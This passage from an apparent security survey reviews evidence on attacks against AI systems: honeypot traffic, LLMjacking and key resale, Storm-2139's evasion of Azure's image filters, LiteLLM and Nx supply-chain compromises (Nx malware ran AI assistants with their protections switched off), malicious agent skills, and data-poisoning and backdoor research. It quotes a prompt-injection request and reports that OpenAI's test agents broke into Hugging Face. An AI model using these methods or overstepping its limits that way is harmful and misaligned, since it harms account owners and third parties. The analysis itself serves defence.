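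One visitor on a Russian network sent a series of attacks that Elzer and colleagues present as a multi-part exploitation campaign. It includes requests for cloud passwords, file paths and models named after catalogued software flaws, though some of the flaw numbers do not exist or have nothing to do with Ollama. One request tries to create a model with an order to ignore all earlier instructions and send users' data to an outside address. But the address is a placeholder under an "example" domain, which is reserved for documentation and cannot be registered, so nobody would have received the data even if the attack had worked. Several other requests tell the server to fetch a malicious model from 127.0.0.1, an address that always means "this same machine". That would make sense if the sender had written the script to test an Ollama server on their own computer. The series looks like an unfinished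 test kit that somebody pointed at the internet, and it is weak evidence of a planned theft.

Elzer and colleagues also sort what they saw under the 16 tactics of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and fill 14, all except "Privilege Escalation" and "Lateral Movement". Very simple behaviour is enough to fill some of these categories, so the total doesn't establish a full range of serious attacks. "Initial Access" and "AI Model Access" both include visitors who used a server that had no password, and "Reconnaissance" includes requests for the list of models. Prompts in foreign languages help to fill "Defense Evasion", although the people who sent them may simply have been writing in their own language. The cryptomining scripts, listed under "Execution" and "Command and Control", are better evidence of serious attacks.

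### What is left of 91,403 attacks

The best-known figure for attacks on AI servers comes from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning through a worldwide network of sensors. It reported that its Ollama honeypots captured 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026. The trade press picked up the number. Arghire's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* gave it as "over 91,000 attack sessions" but also included the details that make it less alarming.

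Two addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, 88 per cent, in eleven days starting on 28 December. One made 49,955 and the other 30,514. They tried more than 73 models, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Chinese open-weight ones, and sent harmless prompts to see which would answer. The most common prompts were "hi" and "How many states are there in the United States?" GreyNoise thinks the purpose was to find misconfigured proxies, which are servers that pass requests on to a commercial provider using the owner's key, so that the owner pays for them.

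Without those two addresses, 10,934 sessions remain over the whole period. They include a server-side request forgery campaign from 62 addresses in 27 countries, which reached 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. Almost all of its requests had the same technical signature, and it used the same kind of callback service that appeared in Ollure's logs. GreyNoise judged that the people behind it were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters", though it suspected that some were pushing the limits of what is acceptable. So at most 9,246 of the 91,403 sessions came from neither the two busy addresses nor the Christmas campaign, and some of those probably came from the same people at other times.

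GreyNoise is far more worried about the two busy addresses. It attributes them to a professional criminal or spy who is building a list of targets, partly because its sensors had already recorded both addresses exploiting other software flaws, more than 200 in all. This is reasonable evidence, although hosting companies can reassign an address or share it among several customers. GreyNoise's other argument, that so many requests "represent investment", is weak, because 80,469 sessions over eleven days is about five a minute, which one cheap rented computer could manage.

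Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in the logs of a honeypot he follows for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that monitors attacks. He drew a different conclusion. He thought the senders were looking for open models "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". They would still be taking computing time that somebody else pays for, but they might not plan to steal data or break into the network.

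### Greetings and guessed keys

The security firm Zenity ran decoys of four programs: Ollama, LangServe, the assistant OpenClaw, and LiteLLM, a gateway that holds a company's keys to several model providers. Its research arm, Zenity Labs, described the requests these decoys received between 22 February and 3 June 2026 in the early stage of an attack, when a visitor is only finding out what is there. Zenity Labs says these requests carried no exploit.

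About 60,000 of the requests, from 235 addresses, were greetings such as "hi" and "ping" or checks of the version number. About 31,000 more, from around 1,000 addresses, were for the list of models. Only 446 were prompts for the model to identify itself. A few machines again sent many of the greetings. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models exactly 2,619 times, or 20,952 requests in all, and another sent "hello" about 23,000 times across 31 models. If Zenity Labs counted these among the 60,000, as its categories suggest, two machines sent nearly three-quarters of that total.

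The second machine also tried 40 different keys, including LiteLLM's well-known default. This was crude password guessing, so it should count as an attempt to get in, even though it exploited no software flaw. The first machine's "Hi" is much harder to classify.

Zenity Labs thinks the traffic points to a broad malicious campaign. It cites the volume of requests, "the absence of verified intent", and the fact that several security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. The flags are some evidence of malice, but an address can be flagged for heavy scanning whoever does it. The absence of verified intent is not evidence of malice, because it would fit a careless researcher equally well.

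HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón, imitated five interfaces, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Ollama. Elzer and colleagues report that it collected 16,682 "attack requests" from 1,229 addresses in 20 days at a single site. That is an average of 834 a day, well within the range of Ollure's decoys, which received from 244 a day at the quietest to 1,859 at the busiest. The HIVE-AI project focused mostly on the risk that attackers could put instructions in their requests to manipulate the language model that sorts its logs.

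These totals measure different things, so adding them together or comparing them to show growth would be misleading. GreyNoise counted a visitor's "hi" as an attack session. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 "attack attempts", a total that must exclude most of the 60,000 greetings and version checks. Elzer and colleagues could have reported more than 290,000 attacks if they had counted as GreyNoise did, or closer to a few hundred if they had counted only requests that would do harm on a vulnerable server.

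### What a honeypot cannot show

Elzer and colleagues report no indirect prompt injection against Ollure, but this is not evidence of how common it is elsewhere. Ollure never opens a web page and has no employees whose AI assistant reads their email, so hidden instructions could not reach it by those routes. It does not train a model either, so nobody could poison its training data. Different software also draws different visitors. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, the cloud-security company Wiz's account of its own decoys, describes intruders who ran commands and installed cryptocurrency miners through programs such as LiteLLM, where a flaw gives direct control of the machine.

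Honeypot operators learn most about attackers who don't check for decoys, because intruders with a specific target ignore them and careful ones can recognise them quickly. A single arithmetic question is enough to expose Ollure's low-interaction version, which gives the same reply to everything. Censys identified suspected honeypots by counting the services on each host, and an attacker could do the same with public scan data.

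The number of attackers is also uncertain. Of the addresses that visited Ollure, 65.38 per cent contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8.27 per cent contacted all four. Elzer and colleagues note that this could mean that a small number of people scan widely, or that large operations spread their work over many addresses. In the second case, 2,793 addresses might belong to a few dozen people.

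Intent is the hardest thing to establish, because a student, a researcher and a thief can all send "What is 7 multiplied by 8?" The best evidence is what a visitor does after he believes he has found a working model. Collecting that evidence requires a convincing decoy, and Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* explains why decoys are difficult to make convincing. If the decoy allows too much, an intruder can use it to harm other people, but if it allows too little, he leaves before showing what he wants.

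A few visitors stayed on Zenity's decoys long enough to show what they were using the servers for. One group ran its own AI agents through a decoy after using up its paid credit with a provider, and error logs showed that it had listed the decoy as a backup in its normal system. Another visitor ran Strix, an autonomous tool for testing website security, through a decoy and aimed it at a live French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Both were stealing computing power, and the second was probably attacking the shop as well, unless its owner had hired him. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes other honeypots whose operators traced visitors to a business that resold this kind of access. Ollure, which offered no model, recorded nobody using it against a third party.

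## How do intruders steal access to AI services and break into the software around them?

Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can use its model for free, but the strongest models run on the servers of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which charge for every request. To use those without paying, a thief needs somebody else's account. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the word "LLMjacking" for this kind of theft in May 2024. Brucato's *LLMjacking* (2024) describes intruders who broke into a server through a 2021 flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, stole cloud credentials and tried them on ten AI services. Sysdig believed they intended to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid.

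Much of the recent evidence comes from a joint report by Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It was published on 2 November 2026, according to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*. Several other outlets covered it, including Help Net Security in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), but their articles all rely on the same report. Google sells cloud services and incident response, so it benefits from alarm about these attacks, but it has also investigated real victims, which honeypot operators cannot do.

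### How a key leaks

A company's software sends its model provider a secret key, called an API key, with every request. A key for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has 52 random letters and numbers, too many for anyone to guess. But by default Azure requires nothing else, so anyone who copies the key can use the service.

Programmers sometimes accidentally publish code that contains a key. One group in Google's report collected keys from public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. More often, the thieves had a general cloud credential, such as a GitHub access token or the key of a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. Such a credential may give access to a company's whole cloud project, including AI services the company has never used.

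A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 got into one cloud system through a misconfigured service account key. It also ran a fake portal for joining a group of chatbot users, where visitors pasted in data that contained an active access token. Websites issue these tokens after login, so the attackers didn't need a password or the second login step.

### How thieves test the key and run up the bill

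Thieves test a stolen key before they use it heavily. According to Clubic, some send requests that limit the model's answer to one token (a word or part of a word). A reply proves that the key is valid, and the charge is too small to trigger an alert for unusual spending.

Intruders then try to get more out of the account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of UNC6993, which tried to create additional keys and switch on AI services in victims' projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another thief signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements for the most expensive models. He kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around limits on how fast one account can send requests, and watched the victim's billing page to track his spending.

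In the largest case, somebody made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. That is about 17 calls a second, at just under two dollars each. A short chat costs far less, so whoever was using the key was probably sending long documents or running agents, which resend a growing record of their work with each call.

These are the worst cases Google chose to describe, and companies are most likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss. The figures are charges, and victims may have paid less if the cloud company waived some of the bill. TechRadar writes that costs can reach six digits "in six minutes", but the passages of Google's report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* refer to large charges "in a matter of hours" and to more than $100,000 in a single day.

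Other thieves deliberately keep each victim's bill small. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes Sysdig's findings from early 2025 that operators spread their customers' requests over dozens or even hundreds of stolen accounts so that no owner would notice a jump in charges. One operator had 55 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek alone. Victims of this method are less likely to appear in statistics.

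### The resale trade

A reverse proxy makes resale possible. It attaches a stolen key to each customer's question, passes the question to the AI provider and returns the answer. The customer pays the reseller and never handles a key, and the provider bills the key's owner. Dark Reading traces the best-known such program to April 2023, a year before Sysdig named the crime.

Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers" and reports that they often leave the break-ins to other groups. One of them, Jet Night, received keys from the thief who ran up the bill of nearly $1 million. In another case, an intruder registered a web address that resembled one of the victim's internal machines and used it to route the victim's AI access to the reseller newapi.pro.

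*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, describes a third reseller, silver.inc. The shop advertised on Discord and Telegram, offered access to more than 30 model providers, and took cryptocurrency and PayPal. Cohen and Fogel noticed that machines linked to silver.inc usually connected to a decoy server two to eight hours after scanners had found it. These machines tried dummy keys, requested a list of the server's models and checked the quality of its answers.

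The advertised prices are easy to compare, though a low price is weak evidence of theft by itself:

| Reseller | Advertised price | Ordinary price | Other evidence of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night | About $60 a month, unlimited | $100 to $250 a month | Google identified a supplier of stolen keys |
| silver.inc | 40 to 60 per cent off | Provider's own price | Linked machines tested decoy servers |
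| CloseRouter | $0.053 per million input tokens for a GLM model | $1.12 | None beyond the price |

The CloseRouter prices come from Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), which covers research by the security company Bitsight. GLM is an open-weight model, so a reseller could run it on rented machines without stealing anything. The price alone would be weak evidence for Google's argument that Jet Night could only make a profit with stolen keys, because many subscribers may hardly use an unlimited plan. The supplier and the outages that Jet Night announced on Telegram make the case much stronger. The outages probably happened when victims cancelled their keys.

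The evidence against silver.inc is less direct. Cohen and Fogel recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days, but they attribute these to several groups, and by late January 2026 a separate campaign accounted for 60 per cent of the traffic. The attackers in that campaign were looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel link silver.inc to someone called "Hecker", partly because that name appeared in the greeting on its administration page. This is good evidence for the alias, but it does not identify the person using it.

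Customers' uses for stolen AI access seem to have changed. CyberInsider reports that Sysdig saw a tenfold rise in requests by July 2024, and that most of the prompts were for role-play. Some users were in countries such as Russia, where the big AI companies do not offer their products. Dark Reading lists school essays and sexual images among the other uses. By 2026 researchers were also finding attack tools. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig describes a tool that ran on somebody's open Ollama server, though Sysdig saw the tool's owner only testing it. Bitsight researchers found a forum seller offering an automated hacking program, MONST3R-AI, into which the buyer pastes stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

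### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented group is the one Microsoft calls Storm-2139, because Microsoft took it to court. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' keys to make forbidden images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. On 27 February 2025 it named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

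According to the complaint, a customer typed a description of a picture into a program called de3u, which sent it to a reverse proxy. The proxy added a stolen key, forwarded the request to Azure and fetched the finished picture. The system could also strip out the hidden label that marked the picture as AI-made. De3u tried to stop Azure from rewriting the customer's words and showed the customer when a filter had rejected the request. Microsoft alleges that this feedback helped the group work out how to get past the filters, and that the defendants produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Three of the alleged users got in without permission but do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

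The court has not tested most of this. It issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Such orders prevent harm while a case continues. To grant the injunction, a judge must think the claim is likely to succeed, but does not decide whether the defendants did what the plaintiff alleges. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases up to June 2026, mentions the court order against the group but no judgment, arrest or conviction. It also mentions prison sentences in Egypt over one phishing service and arrests in Nigeria over another, so Microsoft would probably have included a similar result here.

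Microsoft has also given two accounts of how the group got its keys. On the day it named the four people, it wrote in a blog post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), that they used credentials "scraped from public sources". In the complaint, filed the same day, its lawyers wrote that exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys "is unknown". The complaint is the safer source, because lawyers have to answer to a court for what they file. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Microsoft claims more than $5,000, the minimum that the computer-crime statute requires. An anonymous email to its lawyers mentioned a proxy with more than 3,500 users and possible losses of millions, but Microsoft suspected that several such emails came from group members trying to blame each other.

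### Flaws in the software around the model

Intruders can also take keys from the software that uses them. Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen, and it often holds keys for model providers, databases and cloud accounts. In March 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw in a function that let visitors build public projects without logging in. A visitor could include Python code in the project and the server would run it, so one web request was enough to take control of the server.

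Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the developers published their advisory on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Sysdig set up vulnerable decoys within hours, and the first attack reached them at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. No working attack code was public at the time, so the attackers probably wrote their own from the description of the flaw.

The first four addresses sent identical code, which ran a harmless command and reported the result to a callback service. Sysdig thinks one operator was behind all four, who could have been a criminal or a researcher making a list of targets. The later visitors were plainly hostile. One listed the server's files and tried to install a second program. Another, nearly 25 hours after the advisory, copied Langflow's settings, which normally include its keys, and searched for database files. Sysdig saw six addresses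 in 48 hours, but the two hostile ones sent data to the same server, so there may have been only two operators.

The "20 hours" in Sysdig's headline is therefore the time to the first test, and the first serious attempt to steal secrets came about five hours later. Real Langflow users may have had less time than either figure, because attackers could have reached a real server before they found a decoy. The headline also says that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines", but the systems Sysdig watched were its own honeypots.

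In May 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added an earlier Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used, and federal agencies must fix them by a deadline. An entry is good evidence that a real attack happened, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that none did. The new flaw was not listed when Sysdig published its report on 19 March, although attackers had been using it for a day. The catalogue also doesn't show how many victims there were or what the attackers took.

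Attacks within a day of disclosure are common among flaws that get exploited. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks more than 83,000 flaws in all kinds of software. According to the project, by 2023 attackers were using 44 per cent of exploited flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. Organisations take about 20 days to install a fix. The 44 per cent excludes flaws that nobody exploited, but it suggests that Langflow's users had the same problem as users of other software.

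LiteLLM is an even more convenient target, because one break-in can yield a company's keys to several model providers. Help Net Security reports that Google found an intruder exploiting a flaw in a victim's LiteLLM gateway. This supports what Wiz saw on its honeypots. In the ShadowRay campaign, users had no ordinary fix to install, because Ray's developers had regarded the missing authorisation check as a design decision and expected people to run Ray only on a closed network.

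The model did not matter much in any of these break-ins. The Langflow intruders wanted passwords and keys, and would have taken them from any program that stored them. The ShadowRay cryptominers wanted the powerful hardware that companies buy to run models. Compromised packages and model files are a different problem, because victims install the attacker's code themselves.

### Tokens stolen through a chat assistant

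In August 2025, thieves stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chat assistant that the sales-software company Salesloft provided for its customers' websites. Drift passes visitors' details to the customer's sales records, which are usually in Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and support. For this, each customer gave Drift an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another without a password.

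Salesloft later said that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud system and took customers' tokens. Google's threat-intelligence group reported that the thief used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to copy large amounts of data out of Salesforce. The thief then searched the data for passwords, Amazon keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, because people often paste credentials into support requests. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

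The thief sent ordinary requests to Salesforce with valid tokens and did not have to trick the chatbot. He could have done the same with tokens from a calendar program. The chatbot was useful to the thief because so many companies had connected it to their records. Companies now also connect AI agents to email, files and code, so a similar theft from an agent's supplier could expose much more than sales records.

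### Attacks on AI, or ordinary break-ins?

All this can reasonably be treated as ordinary crime. Thieves were collecting cloud passwords from public code, exploiting unpatched web software and stealing login tokens long before chatbots became popular, and the first LLMjacking case began with a flaw in a website framework. Most security teams also already know how to apply the recommended defences. In IT Brew's article, Morin recommends changing credentials regularly and limiting who can set up AI systems, and Dan Moore of the login-software company FusionAuth recommends credentials that expire quickly and open only what the user needs. Hardly any of these cases would count under NIST's narrow definition.

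In LLMjacking, thieves sell stolen access to AI models, and they follow new releases closely. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and according to Dark Reading, thieves had stolen access to it the next day. A company that monitors its servers but not its use of models could miss a thief's one-token test of stolen access and then learn of the theft from its bill. AI software also tends to keep valuable keys in one place, and Sysdig suggests that the data-science teams who install it may be slower to update it than the staff who run a company's main systems.

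The first answer is more useful to a company choosing its defences, because basic care with passwords and updates would have prevented most of these losses. The second is better for deciding what to count, because these thefts include some of the largest losses in the public record.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. The break-in doesn't fit neatly into MITRE's division between exercises and incidents, because it began as an exercise but had a real victim.

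These thefts are poor evidence about whether attackers use gradients to mislead models, because a thief with a valid key has no reason to mislead one. Storm-2139 is a partial exception, since its customers had to get their requests past Azure's filters after the stolen key had let them in. Microsoft describes them doing this by trial and error, with a program that showed them when a filter had blocked a request.

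## Have adversaries poisoned models, training data, packages or agent add-ons?

Adversaries have repeatedly planted malicious code in the packages, model files and add-ons that people install to use AI. There is much less evidence that they have corrupted a model's training, and nobody has publicly confirmed a hostile backdoor in the weights (the learned parameters) of a widely used commercial model. People call all of this "poisoning", but most of the confirmed cases required no knowledge of machine learning.

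### What researchers mean by poisoning

Most academic work on poisoning concerns the examples a model learns from. Suppose a spam filter learns from messages that users mark as harmless. A spammer who opens thousands of accounts and marks his own messages as harmless will gradually train the filter to let them through.

An attacker can install a backdoor by writing training examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the behaviour he wants. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find the backdoor. Someone with access to the finished weights could instead change them directly.

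Researchers have demonstrated these attacks in the laboratory. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), as few as 250 poisoned documents made language models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted at the earliest stage of training sometimes survived the later stages in small models.

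Security companies also call a package or model file "poisoned" when it contains ordinary malicious code. The model itself may work normally, but the code runs on the computer of whoever installed it.

### Code inside model files

Many open-weight models come as pickle files, Python's own format for saving objects, which contain instructions as well as numbers. Python follows these instructions to rebuild the saved object, and one kind tells it to call a function that the file names. Normally, that function might set up an empty table for the weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands and add a command for it to run. Python runs the command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. The rest of the file can hold a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

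*ShadowPickle* (2026), a paper on scanners for malicious model files, cites press reports from 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, and reports from 2025 of models in broken pickle files that escaped detection. The 2024 finding came from the software-security company JFrog, whose report title, as listed in the references of *PickleBall* (2025), includes the words "silent backdoor". JFrog meant a way to take control of the computer that loads the file, whereas in the academic literature a backdoor is a trigger hidden in the model's weights. JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded some of the files as experiments.

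A larger scan, by the security company Protect AI, had covered about 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025 and flagged "unsafe" or "suspicious" features in 51,700 models. That is nearly 4 per cent, if each model has one repository. But scanners flag files for calling functions that could do harm, and many legitimate models call such functions. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) explains that Hugging Face's own scanner relies on lists of permitted and forbidden functions, which can never be complete, so it will also miss some dangerous files. The number of real attacks could therefore be far below 51,700 and still above 100. Both figures count uploads, not how many people loaded a malicious file.

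Hiding a command in a pickle file is much easier than changing a model's behaviour, and an attacker gets more from it, because the computers of people who work with models often hold cloud passwords and give access to expensive hardware. The best defence is to use a file format that can't run commands. Hugging Face promotes one called safetensors, which stores the model's numbers and has no way to call a function.

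### LiteLLM, compromised twice

Intruders were already looking for unprotected copies of the LiteLLM gateway. In 2026, attackers twice targeted its developers instead, so that customers would install malicious code themselves.

According to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, which presents research by the security company Hudson Rock, the March attack began when a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they built a new version, so the altered tool could read the secret token they used to publish on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The attackers used that token to release two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. The code searched each computer it ran on for cloud keys, passwords and settings, and sent out what it found.

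Users downloaded those versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI says the exposure lasted 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and technology chief, Jaff, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would make only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes even if everybody had received a malicious version.

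The number of victims is harder to establish. Many companies build and test software on automated machines that may download a package again for every job, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data, containing 433,909 files, and matched 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 company domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A match can point to the wrong company. One record had an email address belonging to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the breach was at SiriusXM's subsidiary AdsWizz. Hudson Rock also told Cyber Security News that the archive shows exposed secrets but does not prove that intruders got into every organisation on the list.

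The figures grew as others repeated them. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports 434,000 affected "software pipelines". The writer or the AI system apparently counted every file in the archive as a separate pipeline.

The second attack, in October, started with a key that LiteLLM had leaked. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

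1. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file, but did not cancel the key.
2. On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter that system. There he found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub account.
3. He used the owner's token to collect tokens from two engineers and from several internal systems.
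4. He tried to redirect the release process to his own copy of the code. When he couldn't get approval, he used the owner's powers to switch off the restriction.
5. On 21 October he started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Normally, approval required a device kept in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week.

*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 22 October 2026) reports that the malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and that LiteLLM suspected the intruder had used a recently patched software flaw. A day later the company traced the break-in to an old key, so a database that recorded only the first explanation would have the wrong cause.

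The October attack was partly a way of collecting accounts for LLMjacking. Wang writes that the intruder mainly looked inside LiteLLM's systems for tokens that give access to AI models. According to Help Net Security, the intruder's malware searched victims' computers for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, all AI tools for programmers. Investigators at Wiz saw him testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the theft to find out which AI models they gave access to.

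Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach and that Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP after the March campaign. The article refers to "tens of thousands of users", but this also seems to be a count of downloads.

Attackers have also poisoned other AI packages, much as they do other popular software. In December 2024 they got into the build process of Ultralytics, a package for recognising objects in images, and then stole its publishing token, according to PyPI. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that the altered versions installed XMRig, the cryptocurrency miner that visitors also tried to install on Ollure. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes a malicious version of the French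 AI company Mistral's Python package, which appeared in May 2026 during a campaign that also hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry.

### Malware that used the victim's own AI assistant

Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, isn't an AI product, but its compromise in August 2025 involved AI in a new way. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week. The malicious versions contained a script that ran immediately after installation and checked whether the developer had the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q.

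If the script found an AI assistant, it prompted the assistant to search the computer for files likely to contain access tokens, private keys or cryptocurrency wallets, according to Risky Bulletin. It started the assistants with an option that turns off their built-in protections, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). The script then created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the stolen material there. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relates the attack to "living off the land", an old practice in which intruders use trusted programs already on the machine.

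The assistants received the request as if their own user had typed it, so the attacker did not need a jailbreak or text hidden in a web page. The attack required no adversarial machine learning, but it fits a broad definition of an attack on AI products because the attacker used the assistants without authorization.

The malicious versions were available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025). BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI Tools to compromise NX developer package* estimates from the number of new repositories that about 1,400 developers lost data. Two days later the thieves used stolen tokens to make private repositories public, which affected more than 400 users and organisations and over 5,500 repositories. These numbers cover different harms, and none of them measures how often an AI assistant carried out the search. The malware also shut down a victim's computer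 whenever the victim opened a new command window, which helped people discover the attack quickly.

### Malicious skills for AI agents

An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that shows an AI agent how to do a particular task. Users of the assistant OpenClaw can get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and judged 341 (12 per cent) malicious.

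Of the 341 skills, 335 used the same trick. Each looked like a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, but its documentation told the user to install another program first. That program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Apple computers. *ClawHavoc*, a report on the campaign by the Chinese security company Antiy, also describes mass uploads of disguised skills and fake installation steps. The attackers deceived people, as they do with fake video players and pirated software, and the model's behaviour hardly mattered.

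Other counts differ widely:

| Who counted | What they found |
|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 malicious skills among 2,857 |
| ThaiCERT | More than 230, from 27 January to 1 February 2026 |
| Bitdefender | About 17 per cent of the skills it analysed |
| Antiy, as VPN Central reports it | 1,184, from 12 accounts |

The last three rows come from *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team; Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, which quotes Bitdefender's figure; and VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, a news article and the weakest of the three sources. The counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

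The high percentages probably reflect how easy it was to upload a skill more than how many criminals were involved. According to VPN Central, anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could publish, and one account uploaded 677 of the 1,184. Twelve per cent of a marketplace's skills can be malicious while most of its users install only a few well-known ones. None of these figures measures how many people had their passwords stolen.

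A skill can also contain harmful instructions for the agent, which usually has access to its user's files and logins. Unit 42 warns that an attacker who writes such instructions does not need to exploit a software flaw. The fake email connector in ATLAS needed no such instructions, because its author wrote the theft into its code.

### Publishing text to influence models

Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim could publish it widely and hope that developers collect it as training data or that the chatbot finds it in a web search. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US organisation that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to read the sites, which is one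 reason to suspect that the articles are meant for machines.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story neutrally, then as if the story were true, and then as someone who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers included links to the network's pages.

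A few months later, researchers led by Maxim Alyukov published a smaller test of four chatbots in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found far less disinformation. About 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. Most of the references came in reply to questions on narrow topics that reliable news outlets had hardly covered. The researchers blamed these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, more than successful manipulation of the models.

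The choice of questions explains part of the difference. NewsGuard selected stories because the network had promoted them, and a third of its prompts asked for help spreading them. This is a reasonable way to test whether a chatbot can fail, but it will overstate how often ordinary users get a bad answer. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so a high failure rate helps its business. The academic test covered only a few questions and could easily have missed stories on which the chatbots did worse.

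Neither test shows that the network changed a model's weights. When a chatbot links to a page, it usually found the page by searching while it was answering, and removing the site from the search results would fix this. A claim repeated without a link might come from training, but the same claim often also appears in Russian state media and on social networks. To measure the network's own effect, a developer would have to compare models trained with and without its pages. Flooding a neglected topic with articles could still be a deliberate strategy, even if it works only because nobody else has written about it.

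### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists who object to companies training image generators on their work use calculated changes to images against commercial AI. A University of Chicago team led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao made two free programs for them, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024.

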